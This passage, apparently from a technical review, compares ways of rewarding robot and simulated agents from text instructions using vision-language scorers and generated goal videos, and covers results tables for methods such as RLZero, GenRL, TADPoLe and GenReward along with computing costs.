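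LuciBot instead uses Kling, a commercial video model, without fine-tuning. Kling receives a realistic rendering of the simulated scene and a detailed task description, and generates a video of a human hand doing the task. Because the video starts from that rendering and the camera stays still, each pixel corresponds to the same place in the simulation.

Kling does not always produce a usable video, so LuciBot generates several and has a VLM grade them. The VLM checks whether the video matches the description, whether the hand moves plausibly and whether the scene reaches the goal. It gives the lowest grade to any video in which a new object appears. In one rejected video, the hand spread the butter with a new knife and ignored the one on the table. In a test on 62 videos, 80% of those that passed were usable, and the filter let through 83% of the usable ones. This is a form of scoring against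 text, but the VLM grades only a few finished videos, so no agent can exploit its errors.

Other models then extract simpler information from the best video. LuciBot compares the simulation with the video on four points:

- the outline of the tool at a series of key moments;
- the outline of the target object at the end;
- the three-dimensional shape and position of both at the end, based on estimated depth;
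- whether the target object touches the things it should be touching.

For outlines, the measure is intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the liquid in the final frame of a pouring video covers 100 pixels, all inside the glass. If the simulated liquid covers exactly those pixels, the score is 1. If it also forms a 60-pixel puddle on the table, the score is 100/160, or about 0.63. The GPT-4o reward code for this task measured only the liquid inside the glass, so it did not penalize spilling.

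Qiu and colleagues use these measures to search for a good movement rather than to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The search starts from the tool's path in the video. It tries 128 variations, then samples new ones around the most successful, and repeats this for five rounds. A robot arm then moves the tool along the resulting path. Because the path is fixed, the arm cannot react if something goes wrong, although the same measures could in principle serve as a reward for training a policy that can.

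The video does not have to be physically correct. In one task, the robot had to stretch a rubber band over two sticks. The video showed the stretching incorrectly but ended with the band in the right place, which was enough for the search to succeed. But when Qiu and colleagues left out the contact information, the average score over eight tasks fell from 0.98 to 0.51. GPT-4o assigned these scores from the final images and had also supplied the contact information, so the scores are not fully independent of the method.

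*GenFlowRL* (2025) takes a similar approach to reinforcement learning. The paper notes that generated pixels often contain distortions that destabilize training, so it adapts a video model to generate only the movement of points on the object and derives the reward from that movement.

The pose is the obvious thing to extract for a humanoid. *Learning Diverse Humanoid Tasks via Synthetic Video Scenarios without Real World Data* (2026) describes a pipeline that would suit the kneeling task. A video model generates a person doing the action, and software reconstructs the movement in 3D and transfers it to the robot's body as a reference motion. The prompt asks for a single adult, visible from head to toe, and rules out camera movement, cuts, slow motion and blur, which would make the reconstruction harder.

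*From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) describes a humanoid policy trained to follow recorded human motion, with a reward for matching points on the body. The policy can then follow motions from generated videos without training on them.

### Looking up a policy instead of training one

GenRL, GenReward and LuciBot need a new round of training or search for every instruction. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, do the training in advance, so that a new instruction only requires finding the right policy:

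1. **Imagine.** A video generator built like GenRL's produces 32 frames from the sentence.
2. **Project.** For each generated frame, the program finds the most similar real frame in the agent's past recordings, using SigLIP vectors. It compares short runs of frames, usually three or five, to take speed into account.
3. **Imitate.** The recordings include the joint positions and speeds behind every real frame. The program uses these to pick a policy that spends its time in similar states.

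The last step relies on an agent that has already learned many behaviours from the recordings without any reward. RLZero uses the same kind of forward and backward networks as GenReward, but here they provide the policy itself. During this pretraining, one network learns to describe each state s by a vector φ(s) of 128 numbers. Another learns a whole family of policies, and a second vector z, also of 128 numbers, selects one of them. Pretraining makes the policy for z close to the best possible one for the reward

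r(s) = φ(s) · z

To get a policy for a new task, the program only has to find the z whose reward fits that task best.

For imitation, Sikchi and colleagues use a reward that is high in states that are common in the goal video and rare in the recordings:

r(s) = p_goal(s) / p_data(s)

Finding z is then a linear regression. Pretraining keeps the entries of φ roughly uncorrelated and equal in size, so the solution is approximately the average of φ(s) r(s) over the recordings. A state occurs in the recordings with probability p_data(s), which cancels the denominator of the reward:

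z = Σ p_data(s) φ(s) p_goal(s) / p_data(s) = Σ p_goal(s) φ(s)

So z is the average of φ over the projected goal frames. For example, suppose φ has two entries and its values for three goal frames are (0.9, −0.2), (1.0, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1). Their average is (0.9, 0), so the selected policy steers the agent toward states where the first entry is high, regardless of the second. Calculating z requires no training or further interaction with the environment.

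The theory behind the method supports a slightly different reward, the logarithm of the same ratio. Let p_π(s) be how often a policy visits each state. The divergence between the policy's states and the goal's states is

KL(p_π ‖ p_goal) = −E_π[log(p_goal / p_data)] + KL(p_π ‖ p_data)

A policy that earns more of the logarithmic reward therefore lowers the divergence, as long as it stays close to the recordings. The term KL(p_π ‖ p_data) measures how far it strays from them. Sikchi and colleagues drop that term because the pretrained agent can only do things similar to the recordings. With the logarithm, however, the probabilities no longer cancel, so the program has to train a separate network for each instruction to estimate them. When GPT-4o compared videos of each agent with videos of a baseline agent, the logarithmic version won 82.4% of the comparisons and the simple average won 83.2%,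 so Sikchi and colleagues kept the simple average.

An average does not depend on the order of the frames. If the instruction were to open a drawer and then close it, the same frames in reverse would give the same z. The direction of a movement can still affect z, because each state includes joint velocities, but the order of separate stages is lost.

Sikchi and colleagues argue that imitation avoids reward hacking because matching a given set of states is a definite target. No agent trains against SigLIP's errors in RLZero, but SigLIP still selects the real frames, and any wrong selection goes directly into z.

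The user can also skip the generator and supply a video from elsewhere, even one of a different body. For example, a 3D humanoid imitated an AI-generated video of a cat doing a headstand. On a 2D humanoid, RLZero beat an older imitation method in 40 of 50 comparisons. It did worst on the two AI-generated clips, a backflip and a yoga pose, where it won three of the ten comparisons. On the 3D humanoid it won all 35 comparisons, including 20 with AI-generated clips, so generated video was not a problem in general.

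### Skipping the imagined video

If the result is only a vector z, a network might predict it directly from the sentence. Sikchi and colleagues tested this by running the pretrained agent with random values of z and cutting the recordings into eight-frame clips. They turned each clip into a vector with InternVideo2, calculated the z that would imitate the clip, and trained a small network to predict this z from the clip's vector. To follow an instruction, they adjusted its text vector with GenRL's aligner and gave the result to the network.

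They compared the two versions on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. GPT-4o again judged each version against a baseline agent, five times per instruction:

| Instruction | Wins with the imagined video | Wins without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying down | 5 | 5 |
| Walk like a human | 5 | 4 |
| Run like a human | 5 | 1 |
| Do lunges | 5 | 5 |
| Cartwheel | 4 | 5 |
| Strut like a horse | 5 | 3 |
| Crawl like a worm | 3 | 0 |
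| All | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 23 of 35 (65.7%) |

The imagined video helped overall, but most of the difference came from running and crawling. The direct version did just as well at lying down and lunges. It learned only from clips of randomly chosen policies, which may have contained little running, so better training clips might close part of the gap. The test also covered only one robot. Even if a direct version worked equally well, the user couldn't look at the goal before the agent acts.

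### Using the video as a plan

A generated video can also be used to control a robot without any reward. UniPi (2023) generates a video of a task from a sentence and passes it to an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes two consecutive frames and predicts the action that leads from one to the other. Applying this model to the whole video gives a list of actions, so the agent does not have to learn the task by trial and error. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) describes this as an early design that is still used, while many newer systems integrate image and action prediction more tightly.

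The disadvantage is that mistakes in the video carry over directly into the actions. When Qiu and colleagues had the simulated tools follow the movements in Kling's videos directly, every task they tried failed. LuciBot could correct the mistakes when it used the same kind of video as a starting point for a search. *EVA* (2026) addresses the problem by using reinforcement learning to train the video generator, a version of Wan 2.1, rather than the agent. It uses an inverse dynamics model to reward the generator for videos that a robot could carry out.

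Newer video models have not solved this. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream.exe*, published in June, gave several of them a picture of a simulated kitchen scene and a description of a task. They extracted the robot's movements from each video and carried them out in a physics simulator, over 101 tasks. Two VLMs also rated how physically plausible each video looked:

| Video model | Plausibility rating | Tasks completed |
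|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 2.13 | 16.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | 2.14 | 14.6% |
| Wan 2.7 | 2.12 | 13.6% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 2.04 | 11.2% |
| Veo 3.1 | 1.89 | 6.9% |
| Wan 2.2 | 2.08 | 4.4% |
| LTX 2.3 | 2.39 | 3.9% |

The model with the most plausible videos completed the fewest tasks, and overall, plausibility and success were essentially uncorrelated. In most failures, either the gripper seemed to hold an object without grasping it, or the robot arm moved in impossible ways. Fine-tuning Wan 2.2 on videos from the same simulator made its videos look more like real robot footage but hardly changed its success rate.

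Some of these failures come from the extraction. When Zhao and colleagues put real recordings of the tasks through the same process, the robot completed only 60.4% of the tasks. Using the simulator's exact depth measurements raised this to 98.1%, so estimating depth from video is a major source of error. The robot still did far worse with generated videos than with real ones.

No agent trained on these videos, so the results do not directly measure how well the videos would work as goals. An agent rewarded only for the final state could ignore a false grasp, just as LuciBot's search ignored the incorrect stretching of the rubber band. A reward for following every frame would be more vulnerable to such errors, because the agent might have to imitate something impossible.

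### How goal generation fails

The generator may be unable to depict the goal. RLZero's video model, which has only 43 million parameters, failed to generate Walker kicking, a four-legged robot bunny hopping, or a humanoid raising its hands while standing still. Sikchi and colleagues also found the model sensitive to the wording of the prompt. They expect larger models trained on more data to overcome these problems. Larger models can generate a kick, but the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that they would still make mistakes about contact between objects.

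Complicated scenes are another difficulty. GenRL, trained on a small set of Minecraft recordings, generated the right type of landscape for a prompt, but the images were blurry, and a larger version added only some detail. Mazzaglia and colleagues suggest that a blurry goal may be good enough for finding a beach but not for attacking a zombie.

A generator also produces a goal when the instruction makes no sense for the robot. When Mazzaglia and colleagues gave GenRL the prompt "swan pose" in the simulated kitchen, it generated a goal in which the robot arm imitates a swan. This is harmless, but it means that a generated goal is no evidence that the task is possible.

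Even a well-drawn goal may require something the agent cannot do. When told to open a cabinet in the upper left of the kitchen, GenRL's agent sometimes reached for it but did not open it. Mazzaglia and colleagues think the cabinet probably never opened in the recordings, so the world model could not have learned what opening it involves. RLZero replaces each generated frame with a real one, so the robot can reach every pose individually. But it may not be able to move from one pose to the next in the time available. The policy then comes as close to the poses as the robot's body allows, and the resulting motion may not look much like the video.

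The search for real frames can also go wrong. Sikchi and colleagues found that SigLIP sometimes matches the background instead of the robot, especially when the video comes from a different setting. Nearly symmetrical bodies cause another error. Walker's head and legs differ only slightly in width, so the closest real frame may have a leg where the head should be. The agent would then imitate the wrong pose, even though the generated video was correct.

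A user can catch many of these problems by looking at the generated video and, in RLZero, at the real frames that replaced it. Sikchi and colleagues did this themselves, and chose their test instructions with the generator's abilities in mind. Their success rates therefore apply to instructions that the generator could depict reasonably well, and are likely to be lower for arbitrary instructions.

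## How scoring and goal generation compare on the same tasks

Only a few studies have trained agents on the same tasks with both scoring and goal generation. Agents trained with goal generation usually did better, often by a wide margin, but they usually had other advantages, such as a better learning algorithm or more relevant video. In the most controlled of these tests, goal generation's lead was much smaller.

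### Twenty-five instructions judged by GPT-4o

The broadest comparison is Sikchi and colleagues' test of RLZero, which generates a video of the task and looks up a policy that matches it. They wrote 25 instructions, such as "cartwheel" and "walk using three legs", for four simulated bodies: the two-legged Walker, a four-legged robot, a running robot called Cheetah and a 2D humanoid called Stickman. They ran each method on every instruction with five random seeds, for a total of 125 trials per method.

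Their reference agent learned from an image-text reward like that of Rocamonde and colleagues, computed with SigLIP. GPT-4o then compared videos of the reference agent and another agent, presented in random order, and chose the one that better fitted the instruction. TD3 and IQL in the table are standard learning algorithms, and the reference agent used TD3.

| Reward | How the agent learned | Wins against the reference agent |
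|---|---|---|
| Image-text score | IQL | 64 of 125 (51.2%) |
| Video-text score | TD3 | 50 of 125 (40.0%) |
| Video-text score | IQL | 56 of 125 (44.8%) |
| Generated goal (GenRL) | Practice in a world model | 96 of 125 (76.8%) |
| Generated goal (RLZero) | Choice of a pretrained policy | 104 of 125 (83.2%) |

Both goal-generation methods did far better than the scoring methods, although the eight-win gap between RLZero and GenRL could easily be chance. On the Stickman instruction "praying", which GenRL's developers had used for sitting on the knees, RLZero won four of its five trials and GenRL won three, while the three scoring methods won one of fifteen combined. Scoring did better on a few other instructions. For "stand in place like a dog", the image-text agent won four trials, RLZero three and GenRL two.

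The result for "praying" is surprising because a humanoid had already learned to kneel from CLIP scores in 2023. A likely reason for the difference is that Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid practised for 10 million steps and received a score for whatever it tried. The scoring agents in this comparison learned only from stored recordings, mostly of random exploration, so they could not correct an overestimated score for an untried action by trying it. RLZero and GenRL had the same recordings, but RLZero also had a pretrained family of policies and GenRL had a world model to practise in. The test therefore compares whole systems, and it is unclear how much of the difference between them comes from the reward.

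The instructions also favoured goal generation, because they were chosen with the video generator's abilities in mind. The judge, GPT-4o, is itself a VLM, so it may share some of the scorers' weaknesses, such as missing small differences in pose. It saw only every eighth frame from the first part of each episode. Sikchi and colleagues cite earlier research that found a correlation of up to 79.3% between such judgements and people's, but they did not have people check these results. However, no agent trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, so none could learn to exploit its errors.

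On a measure of how closely each agent matched the states in RLZero's imagined video, RLZero averaged 295, GenRL 246 and the best scoring method 149. This is weak evidence for goal generation, because RLZero chooses its policy to match those same states. An agent that followed the instruction in a different way from the video would get a low number.

A third measure was the similarity between the agent's video and the instruction, as computed by the video-text model InternVideo2. The reference agent, the scoring methods and RLZero all averaged between 0.908 and 0.936. An agent trained on InternVideo2's scores had the highest average and the reference agent had the lowest, yet the reference agent won more than half of the comparisons between the two. The similarity was often high for behaviour quite unlike the instruction, which would make it a poor reward and led Sikchi and colleagues to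 conclude that it is a poor way to evaluate behaviour.

### The same world model with either reward

Mazzaglia and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the reward. They compared GenRL with an agent that had the same world model, recordings and video-text model. GenRL turns the sentence into goal states, while the other agent converts its imagined states into InternVideo2 vectors and compares those with the sentence. They also built a version that used SigLIP's image vectors.

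The results below are each task's true reward, averaged over ten seeds and scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 1 is expert behaviour. All three agents trained in the world model.

| Task | Image-text score | Video-text score | Generated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, standing | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Stickman, standing | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
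| Four-legged robot, running | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Walker, running | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Stickman, running | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Kitchen, turning on a burner | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| All 14 tasks | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Goal generation still outperformed video-text scoring, but by only 0.10. The best video-text agent without a world model averaged 0.41, so adding the world model helped much more than switching to a generated goal. This suggests much of the gap in Sikchi and colleagues' comparison also came from how the agents learned.

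Image-text scoring was as good as a generated goal for standing but nearly useless for running, which a single image cannot specify. Generated goals beat video-text scores on three of the four running tasks and tied on the fourth, but made almost no difference to four-legged walking. Video-text scoring did better than generated goals on the burner task, perhaps because GenRL's goals contain slight movement.

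The recordings included agents training on these tasks with the true rewards, so each method's reward only had to pick out behaviour already in the data. But the gap was about the same in a separate test on a wider set of tasks, where GenRL averaged 0.76 and video-text scoring averaged 0.67.

### TADPoLe and CLIP as scorers

TADPoLe uses a diffusion model but generates no goal, so comparing it with CLIP shows only which model is the better scorer. Luo and colleagues tested the two on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. In both cases they added the text reward to a sparse signal for success. They trained ten agents per task with each reward, and also ten with the success signal alone:

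| Task | Success signal alone | With CLIP reward | With TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Close door | 99.7% | 79.7% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 74.7% | 10.0% | 45.3% |
| Close drawer | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Open window | 94.3% | 9.7% | 74.0% |
| Close window | 93.0% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Push coffee mug | 46.3% | 4.0% | 18.6% |
| Press button | 86.7% | 30.0% | 73.0% |
| Push ball into net | 12.7% | 5.3% | 25.0% |
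| Pull lever | 0% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Average | 60.7% | 25.0% | 50.6% |

The paper's main result for robot arms is that TADPoLe had twice CLIP's average success rate. However, using the success signal alone worked better than adding either of them to it. Adding TADPoLe helped with opening the door and pushing the ball, but on most of the other tasks it hurt performance, though less than CLIP did. The results for the success signal alone appear only in the paper's appendix, along with two tasks that no method solved.

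CLIP may be especially weak in this simulator. *MARVL* (2026), a paper on VLM rewards for robot arms, examined CLIP's vectors for images of five Meta-World tasks from three camera angles. The vectors grouped by camera angle rather than by task, so much of what CLIP picks up in these images has little to do with the task. The images also often matched the wrong task's description.

On the humanoid, the two scorers were nearly equal at standing, with average true returns of 254 for TADPoLe and 247 for CLIP. For kneeling, 16 of Luo and colleagues' 25 viewers thought TADPoLe's video fitted the prompt, and 12 thought CLIP's did. The paper's main table reports these votes as a tick for TADPoLe and a cross for CLIP, which makes a four-vote difference look like success and failure. The result for a standing dog was much clearer, at 21 votes to 4.

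For walking, the fair opponent is a scorer that also sees several frames. Luo and colleagues used ViCLIP, a video version of CLIP, and gave it eight frames at a time:

| Reward | Humanoid walking | Dog walking |
|---|---|---|
| ViCLIP | 25.5 ± 40.5 | 14.7 ± 9.8 |
| Video-TADPoLe | 145.6 ± 48.2 | 60.2 ± 8.8 |
| True reward | 275.1 ± 9.2 | 280.1 ± 3.1 |

Video-TADPoLe had an advantage because its results come from the best of four window lengths. The true return may also exaggerate the gap for the humanoid. ViCLIP's humanoid stepped sideways with a lopsided posture, which earned little return, but most viewers still accepted it as walking. The dog's return of 60 is hard to interpret because an agent trained on reward code written by GPT-3.5 got 63, and most viewers did not think that agent was walking.

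### Generated videos for robot arms

Wang and colleagues tested GenReward on five harder Meta-World tasks, most of which require the arm to grasp an object and move it. Adding GenReward to the environment's dense reward raised the agent's return from 398 to 822 on picking an object from a bin, from 154 to 814 on placing one on a shelf, and from 193 to 582 on lifting one out of a hole.

The paper also compares GenReward with RoboCLIP, Diffusion Reward and TADPoLe on these five tasks, but mostly as curves. Wang and colleagues give exact numbers for four other tasks in their supplement, where TADPoLe does not appear:

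| Task | Environment's reward alone | RoboCLIP | Diffusion Reward | GenReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking (return) | 640 ± 74 | 695 ± 94 | 28 ± 2 | 782 ± 110 |
| One-legged robot, standing (return) | 646 ± 161 | 589 ± 44 | 776 ± 58 | 821 ± 96 |
| Robot hand, opening a door (success) | 60% ± 20 | 70% ± 20 | 0% | 90% ± 10 |
| Robot arm, reaching (success) | 25% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 | 60% ± 10 | 85% ± 5 |

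GenReward has the highest average on all four tasks, but its lead over RoboCLIP on walking is within the variation between results. RoboCLIP can use either a sentence or a demonstration video. Wang and colleagues do not specify which they used, so the comparison with RoboCLIP may not be a comparison with text scoring.

The GenReward paper doesn't explain whether the competing methods received the environment's reward. On walking, Diffusion Reward had a return of 28, while the environment's reward alone gave 640. This suggests that Diffusion Reward's agent either did not receive that reward or received too large a bonus on top of it. If the competitors had to learn without the environment's reward, the comparison heavily favors GenReward. GenReward also had a video model fine-tuned on expert robot videos, except on walking and standing.

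Chen and colleagues compared TeViR with RoboCLIP on eight Meta-World tasks, with the environment's reward removed from every method and three runs of 2 million steps each. TeViR learned all eight tasks to some degree, while RoboCLIP failed at almost all of them. In the window-closing task, for instance, RoboCLIP's agent moved toward the window but did not close it.

This is better evidence that a generated video can replace the environment's reward, but TeViR had far more information about the tasks. Chen and colleagues trained its generator on 30 expert videos of each task from each of three cameras, whereas RoboCLIP had only a sentence describing the task. VIPER and Diffusion Reward also learn from expert videos, but they too failed at most of the tasks, so expert videos alone don't explain TeViR's success. Generating a video of the whole task in advance probably helped.

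Chen and colleagues also tested how much errors in the video matter. They replaced one frame in eight with an irrelevant or out-of-order image and compared TeViR with UniPi, which converts the video directly into actions. On pressing a handle, TeViR's success rate fell from 100% to 87% and UniPi's from 100% to 40%. On closing a window, TeViR's fell from 97% to 57% and UniPi's from 97% to 10%. With two bad frames in eight, TeViR's success rate was 27% on the handle and 33% on the window. An agent trained with a video-based reward can tolerate some errors because it can still find a working movement by trial and error.

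### Why TADPoLe does well in one paper and badly in another

TADPoLe beat CLIP in its own paper but did worse than every other method in Wang and colleagues' main comparison. On bin picking, the TADPoLe agent never touched the object. Wang and colleagues don't explain this result, but several differences between the two studies probably contributed.

One reason the results differ is the choice of baseline. Luo and colleagues emphasized the comparison with CLIP, which was a weak baseline in Meta-World, while Wang and colleagues compared TADPoLe with the environment's dense reward, which is much harder to beat. Luo and colleagues had also already found that adding TADPoLe to a simple success signal lowered average success, so the two papers' results conflict less than they seem to.

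The two papers also used mostly different tasks. Many in TADPoLe's paper need only a push or a pull, while Wang and colleagues chose tasks that need a secure grasp. A gripper near an object looks much like a gripper holding it, so a model that scores one frame at a time gives little guidance during the grasp. Placing an object on a shelf is the only task in both papers, and TADPoLe's own paper reports a 0% success rate on it.

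The size of the bonus may also matter. TADPoLe gives a reward of roughly 0 to 1 at every step, which could add up to about 256 over one of Wang and colleagues' episodes, more than the 154 that the dense reward alone produced on the shelf task. An agent could earn much of this bonus by holding a pose that the diffusion model scores highly. GenReward's video term is tiny by comparison, so it can do little to distract the agent. If Wang and colleagues instead used TADPoLe without any environment reward, its agents lacked the success signal that they had in the original tests. Running TADPoLe with and without environment reward on both sets of tasks would help settle the question.

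### A comparison that seems to be missing

A brief search found no study that tests goal generation against a VLM grader from 2026. All the comparisons above tested it against models that measure similarity, such as CLIP, SigLIP, S3D and InternVideo2, which could not answer questions about what the robot had done.

Recent papers on scoring tend to compare scorers with one another. Chen and colleagues compared VLM-AR3L, published in July 2026, with baselines that also derive rewards from a written goal and images, and included hand-written rewards for reference. Luo and colleagues compared MVR, published in March, with VLM baselines based on Rocamonde and colleagues' method and RoboCLIP, and gave RoboCLIP a newer video model.

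Either method could do better in the missing comparison. Graders have improved a lot, as Flora-Rewarder's low error on robot videos shows, but video generators have improved too, and RLZero's was tiny. A fair test would use the same learning algorithm and amount of practice for both rewards, and have people judge the results. It would also have to account for how often each method gives a reward. Graders like RoboReward work best when they give one score at the end of an episode, while a generated video can provide a reward at every step, which makes learning easier even if the grader is more accurate.

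### Which tasks suit which approach

The table below lists suggested starting points for different kinds of task. Most rows depend on one or two studies, so the suggestions are first guesses.

| Feature of the task | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a simple pose, such as standing | Image-text scoring | It matched generated goals in Mazzaglia and colleagues' tests and needs no generator |
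| Running or other fast movement | Goal generation | It beat video-text scoring on three of four running tasks with the same world model |
| An unusual pose or movement, with only stored recordings to learn from | Goal generation | RLZero and GenRL won most of their comparisons in this setting |
| Behaviour that is missing from the recordings | Scoring, with live practice | A world model cannot reliably depict what it has never seen, but a practising agent may discover it |
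| Several stages, such as getting up from the floor | Either approach, if it tracks the stages | A single score against the final goal does not distinguish lying, kneeling and crouching, as Choi and colleagues point out |
| A robot-arm task with expert videos available | Goal generation | TeViR learned from such videos without the environment's reward |
| A robot-arm task with a reliable success signal | The success signal alone | Adding CLIP or TADPoLe lowered average success |

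## The data and computing each method needs

The choice of method also depends on what data and computing power a user has. A CLIP reward needs no recordings of the robot, but it may have to score millions of images for every new task. RLZero can follow a new instruction in under half a minute, but only after someone has recorded millions of steps of the robot moving and trained an agent on them.

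### What each kind of data fixes

Most of these methods start from models that somebody else trained on internet data, although VIPER and Diffusion Reward train their own video models on expert recordings. The methods differ in what data the user has to supply:

| Data beyond pretraining | Methods | Published amount | Problem it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | CLIP scoring, TADPoLe | None | None, so the scene has to look familiar to the model |
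| Unlabelled interactions | GenRL, RLZero | 5 to 12 million steps per body (RLZero) | Goals that show the wrong body or surroundings |
| A few demonstrations or pictures | Choi and colleagues' stage rewards, adapted Video-TADPoLe | 40 frames from an expert's run, or 20 still pictures of each body | A scorer that doesn't recognize the stages of the task, or the robot |
| Expert videos | VIPER, Diffusion Reward, TeViR, GenReward | 90 videos per task (TeViR) | A model that doesn't know what doing the task looks like |
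| Labelled failures | RoboReward | 45,072 scored examples, including successes | High scores for failed attempts |

Users who collect no data often have to change how the scene looks instead. Rocamonde and colleagues recoloured their humanoid, and Luo and colleagues placed TADPoLe's humanoid and dog on green grass under a blue sky. Such changes are easy in a simulator but harder in a laboratory.

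Unlabelled interactions show what the agent's body looks like and what its actions do. For three of their four bodies, Sikchi and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, using an exploration program that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The program found few useful behaviours for Stickman, the 2D humanoid, even after 10 million steps. They attribute this to the number of joint forces its policy has to control, but Stickman has 10 of these and the four-legged robot has 12, so the difficulty of staying upright may matter more.

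To fill the gap, they added 2 million steps from agents that were learning basic skills from hand-written rewards. Some of GenRL's recordings also came from agents in training. "Unlabelled" recordings therefore have no captions or rewards, but collecting them may still have required a reward function.

A few pictures or demonstrations are much easier to collect, and they mainly help a model recognize what it sees. Expert videos also show how the task unfolds, and they need not come from the agent's own environment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GenReward's video generator on Bridge, a public collection of real robot-arm videos, and then trained agents in the Meta-World simulator. Two other collections of robot-arm videos also led to better agents than the environment's reward alone. TeViR instead used videos of the same tasks its agents had to learn.

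Wang and colleagues list GenReward as needing no demonstrations. It needs none for the tasks the agent learns, but its generator learned from expert videos of other tasks.

Expert videos contain few failures, so a scorer trained only on them tends to give scores that are too high, as RoboReward 4B did when it was trained without added failures. Lee and colleagues describe generating those failures as too slow to do while an agent trains, so they did it once at the start, instead of in every episode, and trained a smaller model on the results.

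### A formula for the cost

The cost of training an agent on one task is roughly

cost = N × (c_sim + c_render + k × c_score) + U × c_update + A + G

where

- N is the number of environment steps;
- c_sim and c_render are the costs of simulating and rendering one step;
- k is the number of times the scorer runs per step, and c_score is the cost of each run;
- U is the number of policy updates, and c_update is the cost of each one;
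- A is the cost of adapting a model before training, for example by fine-tuning it;
- G is the cost of generating the goal image or video.

If only the reward depends on images, the program can skip rendering the steps that it does not score. The published settings differ most in N and k:

| Method | Environment steps (N) | Scorer runs per step (k) | Total scorer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, humanoid kneeling | 10 million | 1 | 10 million |
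| TADPoLe, humanoid or dog | 2 million | 2 | 4 million |
| GenReward, robot arm | 1 million | 1/128 | about 7,800 |
| RoboReward, real robot arm | 6,000 | at least 1/70 | at least 86 |

For the kneeling task, Rocamonde and colleagues ran images through CLIP in 3,125 batches of 3,200, splitting the rendering and scoring across four GPUs. After the first 50,000 steps, they also made one policy update per step, or nearly 10 million in all. If each update takes a few milliseconds, the updates take about as much computing as the scoring. A and G are both zero.

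TADPoLe runs its model less often than this, but each run takes more computation. Its diffusion model has about 1.3 billion parameters, of which 866 million are in the network that predicts the noise. Another 340 million are in the text network, which needs to process the prompt only once. At an assumed 50 milliseconds per prediction, 4 million predictions would take about 56 hours. Luo and colleagues ran each experiment on a single GPU.

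Video-TADPoLe needs more computation because its windows overlap. With four-frame windows that move one step at a time, the model processes each frame four times and makes two predictions each time. Over 2 million steps, this adds up to 16 million single-frame predictions from a larger network. The later version uses eight-frame windows that start every four steps, so it processes each frame twice and needs half as much computation per step.

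The figures for GenReward are complete enough to fill in most of the formula. Wang and colleagues report these times for training an agent for 1 million steps on a pick-and-place task:

| Reward | Training time |
|---|---|
| Environment's dense reward only | 102 hours |
| GenReward | 106 hours |
| Diffusion Reward | 109 hours |
| RoboCLIP | 119 hours |

Simulation, rendering and policy updates therefore take about 102 hours, and GenReward's scoring adds about 4. That is less than 2 seconds for each of its 7,800 scores, even though each one covers 16 frames. RoboCLIP adds 17 hours, which is odd because its original form scores only once per episode. That would be about 3,900 scores here, at 16 seconds each. Wang and colleagues may have run it more often, or the machines may have been busier, so a difference of a few hours in this table probably means little.

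The table omits the largest use of computing, which is fine-tuning the video generator. This took seven days on 16 GPUs, or 2,688 GPU-hours, as much as 25 complete training runs if each agent trains on one GPU. Wang and colleagues list the computation of rewards during training as a limitation of their method, but by their figures it is a small part of the total. The fine-tuned generator can make videos for many tasks, so the fine-tuning time per task falls from 538 GPU-hours with five tasks to 27 with a hundred.

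RoboReward's fine-tuning used less data. Lee and colleagues went through the 45,072 examples three times in batches of 32, for about 4,200 updates, and left the image network unchanged. They have published the model, so A is zero for anyone who uses it as it is.

On a real robot, the number of steps matters most because the robot cannot run faster than real time. At five steps per second, RoboReward's 6,000 steps take 20 minutes of movement, plus the time to reset the scene. At that rate, the 10 million steps of the kneeling task would take 23 days without a pause. A faster scorer would not shorten either time. Lee and colleagues kept the number of steps small by starting from a policy that already succeeded occasionally.

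### What sparser scoring gives up

Scoring less often reduces computing. If TADPoLe scored one step in every 128, its predictions would take 26 minutes instead of 56 hours, but the agent would have to learn which of the 128 actions led to the reward.

Delay also weakens the reward, because training multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. With the kneeling task's factor of 0.95, a reward at the end of a 100-step episode is worth 0.6% of its full value at the first step, so it would hardly affect the agent's first actions. Wang and colleagues use a factor of 0.997, so a reward 128 steps away keeps 68% of its value. A user who switches to sparser scoring should therefore check the discount factor too.

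Sparse scores also carry little information. RoboReward has five possible scores, so 86 scores contain at most 200 bits, about as much as 25 characters of text. This can be enough to improve a policy that already succeeds 5% or 10% of the time, like the one Lee and colleagues started with. A robot arm moving at random would get the lowest score nearly every time, so it would learn almost nothing.

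Agents can learn better when a VLM grades partial progress instead of only judging success or failure. Lee and colleagues tested this on three tasks in Robomimic, a robot-arm simulator, again starting from policies trained on demonstrations. They fine-tuned a VLM to give one reward at the end of each episode, either a progress score or a verdict of success or failure. Agents trained on the progress scores did nearly as well as agents trained on the simulator's own success signal, while those trained on the verdicts did significantly worse. The simulator's signal was as sparse as the verdicts, so the gap was probably due to the VLM's errors. A wrong verdict can reward a failure as a full success, whereas a wrong progress score may be off by only one level.

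A sparse reward can still require scoring every step. Baumli and colleagues reward the agent only when CLIP detects that it has reached the goal, so they have to run CLIP at every step. Omitting partial credit therefore saves no computing, but it gives some protection against an agent that collects small rewards without finishing, since the episode ends as soon as CLIP detects success.

Methods such as RL-VLM-F save computation without making the reward sparse, because a small network scores most of the images. However, the small network adds its own errors and needs new labels when the agent reaches unfamiliar situations.

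### Whether a larger scorer is worth the cost

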